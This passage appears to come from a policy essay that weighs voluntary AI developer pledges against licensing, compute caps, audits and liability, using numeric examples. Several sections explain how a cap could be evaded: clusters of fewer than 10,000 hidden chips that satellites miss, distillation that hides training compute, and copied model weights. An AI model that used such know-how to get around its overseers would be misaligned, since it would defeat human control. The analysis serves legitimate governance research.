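Critics also fear *capture*, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Under Thomas's plan, the body might have only a dozen members, who would fund it and each have a seat on its board. Their employees could also help write the audit rules. Thomas accepts that capture is a real danger but points out that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. He recommends independent directors and strong protection for whistleblowers. He is less worried that large developers would use the rules to keep out newcomers, because computing already costs far more than compliance would.

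The record in finance partly supports both sides. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted certain prices, which kept trading expensive for customers. FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police the dealers, had not stopped the practice. The SEC then required it to put more outsiders on its board, and Thomas takes this as a sign that such bodies can improve. But the researchers found the pattern in public price data, and nobody outside an AI company has comparable data on how it tests its models. The capture of an AI body could therefore go unnoticed for longer, unless the supervising agency had its own access to the companies.

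Thomas, posting as Mark on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that the proposal doesn't yet specify many details of how to adapt and govern such a body.

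## Could a commitment replace licensing or a compute limit?

Thomas's industry body could demand further tests before a release, which is already close to licensing. A compute limit is less selective because it applies regardless of a model's test results. Both rules apply before any harm occurs, so a commitment can replace them only if it also stops a dangerous model before it causes harm.

### The steps of a licence

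*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) makes the case for licensing, drawing on aviation, drug manufacturing and banking. The simpler version requires a licence only to release a model, as with a new drug. The paper says this might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company can use a powerful model internally without selling it. Requiring a licence to develop a model would cover those cases. The United States already requires something similar for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs.

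A licence involves five steps:

1. *Application.* The developer tells the agency what it plans to train or release.
2. *Evidence.* The developer submits test results and safety plans. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe.
3. *Approval.* The agency accepts or refuses the application.
4. *Conditions.* The developer must, for example, protect the model from theft and report incidents.
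5. *Revocation.* The agency withdraws the licence if the developer breaks the conditions or new dangers appear.

Under the same proposal, a government could introduce these steps gradually, starting with advance notice of large training runs, moving on to mandatory risk assessments, and perhaps eventually requiring approval. Anderljung and his co-authors would also reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate.

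The strictest bill in Congress, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need authorisation to work on advanced models and approval to deploy them, and they could lose that authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

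Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced a milder bill on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would have 30 days, and possibly another 30, to examine a model before its release. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed the deadline.

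Anthropic has also proposed letting a public agency block risky models, but the draft bill it circulated in October 2026 leaves the decision to a federal judge. The judge could order a suspension only if the Commerce Department asked for one and the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

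The proposals differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Suppose an agency can examine two models at a time, each review takes 60 days, and developers submit 20 models a year. The agency can review about 12 a year. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, developers could release the other eight without a finished review. Under a drug-style licence, those eight would wait, and the queue would grow by eight every year. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could release all 20 unless a judge intervened.

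### Which steps a promise can perform

A developer can give notice, supply evidence and accept conditions without a law requiring it to. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI collect similar evidence. A developer can also promise to withdraw a model, but it can't keep that promise once it has published the weights, because it can't recall the copies.

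Approval is harder to replace. Suppose 5 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and an evaluation flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average, it flags 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing a model is worth 1 to the developer and to society. A dangerous model does harm of 10, of which the developer bears 2.

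Releasing a flagged model is bad for society on balance, because the expected harm is 3 and the benefit is 1. The developer would still rather release it, because it expects to bear only 0.6 of those 3 units of harm. An evaluator that can only give advice does not change this. A promise to obey the evaluator would hold if breaking it carried an expected penalty above 0.4. For a model worth $10 billion, the penalty would have to exceed about $4 billion, which is 4,000 times California's maximum fine for a violation.

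A developer could give an outsider a real veto by contract. For example, the developer's cloud provider could agree with an independent foundation to host its new models only if an evaluator had certified them. The foundation would need the right to sue, and it would have to refuse to waive the contract, like the third party to the bet in Schelling's house sale. But the contract would not cover new developers, whereas a licensing law would apply to them from the start.

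The US government has already improvised something like license revocation by using export restrictions. Anthropic stopped access to two models on 12 June 2026 because of the restrictions and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them. The AI Kill Switch Act would create an explicit power to order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes incidents during structured testing and systems not offered to others. The bill might therefore not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill.

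### What licensing costs

A 60-day review is long in a close race. If every American developer has to wait, their relative positions stay roughly the same, but foreign rivals gain two months. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill also requires a review after any substantial modification, which could delay a major safety fix.

Reviewers also make mistakes. In the example, an agency that blocked every flagged model would stop 9.5 safe models for every 4 dangerous ones. This is worthwhile if each dangerous model does harm of 10, since the agency prevents harm of 40 and gives up benefits of 13.5. If each did harm of only 3, the agency would prevent harm of 12 and still give up benefits of 13.5. So the case for licensing depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and how well evaluators can tell dangerous models from safe ones.

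Anderljung and his co-authors worried that an agency without its own experts would depend on the companies for information, making it more vulnerable to capture by them. They suggested waiting periods before former regulators may work for the companies they regulated, and subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Fixed costs are the main barrier to entry. A $20 million application adds little to the cost of a $10 billion model, but it would use a fifth of a start-up's $100 million budget. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adds the risks that development moves to countries with weaker rules and that the state abuses the information it collects.

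Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which uses the American regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power as models, expects an AI scheme to be more flexible than they are. But licensing doesn't guarantee this flexibility, and an agency that feared blame for a disaster would have reason to act slowly. A voluntary evaluation has the opposite problem, because the developer can shorten it when a rival gets close.

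### Counting computation

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposed international agreements with caps between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Three of them also set a lower threshold, at 10^22 or 10^25, above which a run would need monitoring or a licence.

Bills in Congress also use compute thresholds. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill that would require federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sanders and Casar's bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It would be a cap during the pause and a licensing threshold afterwards.

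Engineers can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the model or from the hardware. Most language models take about 6 operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. The total is also the number of chips times their speed times how long they run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Assuming chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, here and in later estimates, 10,000 H100s would perform 10^25 operations in 29 days. The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and could perform 10^27 operations in about 19 days.

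Regulators also have to decide which operations count toward a compute limit. A developer can use a large model to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an early case in which the smaller model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. A limit that counted only the smaller model's training would miss most of the computation used to create it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that training could one day consist mostly of running models to produce artificial training data. A developer could evade its own promise to stay below a limit in the same way unless the promise defines which operations count.

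### Checking a cap

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: stopping known data centres from breaking the rule, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. Inspectors can watch a known data centre and, as a last resort, cut its power. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

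Hidden chips are the weak point. One program that searches satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But an owner trying to hide its chips might conceal a much larger cluster.

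Hidden clusters matter more when the compute cap is low. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27 operations, but only three days to reach 10^24. Even 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 in a month. A high cap is therefore fairly easy to check, but checking a low one requires finding clusters that satellites tend to miss.

### How better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap permits the equivalent of nine times as much computation after two years. To allow no more than today's capabilities, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year. A cap of 10^27 operations would fall to about 10^26 in two years, and to about 10^25 in a little over four.

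Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6 times a year when the training data and the model's size stay the same. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 times a year. Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reaches 60 with one way of weighting the data, but its best guess is about 20.

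| Efficiency gain per year | Fixed cap after two years, in today's terms | Years until 10,000 hidden H100s could match today's 10^27 run in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 9.8 |
| 3 times | 9 times | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 2.0 |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 1.1 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's estimate covers only better algorithms, while the higher figures also include better data and other advantages of building a model later. A regulator should give more weight to the broader measures, because a company trying to match a forbidden model could use all of those advantages.

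A cap might also slow the erosion. The Epoch AI article argues that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that work better at larger scale, and a cap would stop the scale from growing. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that many past innovations had needed little computation, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, would therefore restrict research as well. Research would be much harder to police than data centres, which satellites can see.

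A cap on training compute greatly slows the growth of effective compute, even as efficiency gains erode the cap. Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Combined with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, this increases effective compute 15-fold each year, or 225-fold in two years. Under the cap, only efficiency improves, so the two-year increase is 9-fold.

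A compute threshold has to be lowered as training becomes more efficient. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that Sanders and Casar's bill would let the head of the new department adjust the threshold. Congress Docket notes that under S. 2938, Congress would have to approve a new definition. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, two years of deadlock would leave the threshold nine times too high. Developers could adjust a voluntary limit faster, but they would have to keep tightening it, and every cut would make breaking the commitment more attractive.

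### Matched pledges by the largest developers

Suppose only five companies have enough chips for a 10^27 training run, and all five pledge to stay below that size. While they keep their word, the pledges have the same effect as a cap. Their data centres are too large to hide, but one that normally serves customers could switch to training for 19 days, so rivals would still need to know what the chips were doing. Evaluators with access to each company's records could check this. The pledges can therefore cover known data centres, but they provide no way to track chips sold to others or find hidden ones.

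All five developers also have to keep the pledge. If each is 95 per cent likely to do so in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it for two years is about 60 per cent.

Next, suppose a sixth company that has not signed can train a model with 10^26 operations and increases the size of its training runs fivefold each year. It reaches 10^27 in about 17 months. The five can then keep their pledge and let it overtake them, or abandon the pledge, as a conditional commitment would allow. A national cap would stop the newcomer only if it operated in that country. The pledges would at least give governments about 17 months to pass a law or negotiate with other countries.

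Chip suppliers could extend the pledges to newcomers by refusing to sell large clusters to anyone who had not signed. This might work because there are so few suppliers. But the suppliers would lose sales, and competition authorities could treat the refusal as an illegal boycott unless a law permitted it.

### When penalties come too late

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits after harm with rules set in advance. Lawsuits leave safety decisions to firms, which usually know their own risks better than regulators do, and require courts to act only when something goes wrong. Rules work better when a firm can't pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims may never sue because the harm is spread among many people, appears years later or is hard to trace.

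In its simplest form, what a firm expects to pay is

```
probability of harm × chance of a successful suit × (the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller)
```

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and a $300 million precaution would cut its probability from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $1 billion. A developer with assets of $100 billion and a 50 per cent chance of being held liable would save only 0.001 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $50 million, so it would not take the precaution.

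Shavell (2005) studied a partial remedy, which is to require anyone engaged in a risky activity to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance. This improves incentives, but no developer could hold a trillion dollars, and a high minimum would shut out careful small companies. Lenders and suppliers may also have a claim on the assets. Common Dreams' opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. The article argues that such commitments also strongly discourage any pause.

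A promise backed by a deposit can avoid part of this problem, because the developer pays for breaking it whether or not a catastrophe follows. The expected penalty only has to offset what the developer gains by breaking the promise. If outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that the $300 million precaution is missing, a $600 million deposit is enough, and the developer can afford it. But if breaking a promise to pause were worth $60 billion, the deposit would have to be $120 billion, more than the developer owns. Reputation has a similar limit, since a company can't lose more than its future business is worth.

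Penalties can deter a developer from causing irreversible harm if it expects a penalty as large as the harm. But they won't stop a developer that wrongly believes its model is safe. A second review by an agency can catch some of these mistakes. If the developer misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and the agency independently misses 20 per cent of those, only 4 per cent get past both. The benefit is smaller if both use the same tests. An evaluator appointed under the developer's own commitment can provide the same check, but it prevents the mistake only if the developer has to follow its decision.

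Barnett argues that a single failure could end the protection a compute cap provides. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but it can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and it is hard to prove that every copy is gone. A government that relied on pledges would therefore be safer if it also tracked chips, so that it could still impose a cap before a pledge failed.

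The four main types of rule compare as follows.

| Rule | Coverage | Ease of verification | Penalty needed | How far a promise can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Every developer the law names, including unwilling ones | Easy to see whether a document exists, harder to see whether it is true | Small, unless the truth would be very damaging | Largely, for developers willing to publish |
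| Audit | Every developer the law names | Moderate, depending on the auditor's access and independence | Moderate: more than the developer gains by hiding a bad result | Largely, if a contract guarantees access and lets the auditor publish |
| Licence | Everyone who trains or releases a covered model, including newcomers | Easy for public releases, hard for internal use | Large: more than an early release is worth, or the power to shut a model down | Notice, evidence and conditions, but a veto only by contract, and nothing for newcomers |
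| Compute limit | Everyone with enough chips, but only in countries that adopt it | Fairly easy for large clusters, poor below about 10,000 H100s | Very large, because one breach could win the race | Temporarily, while every developer with enough chips has signed and complies |
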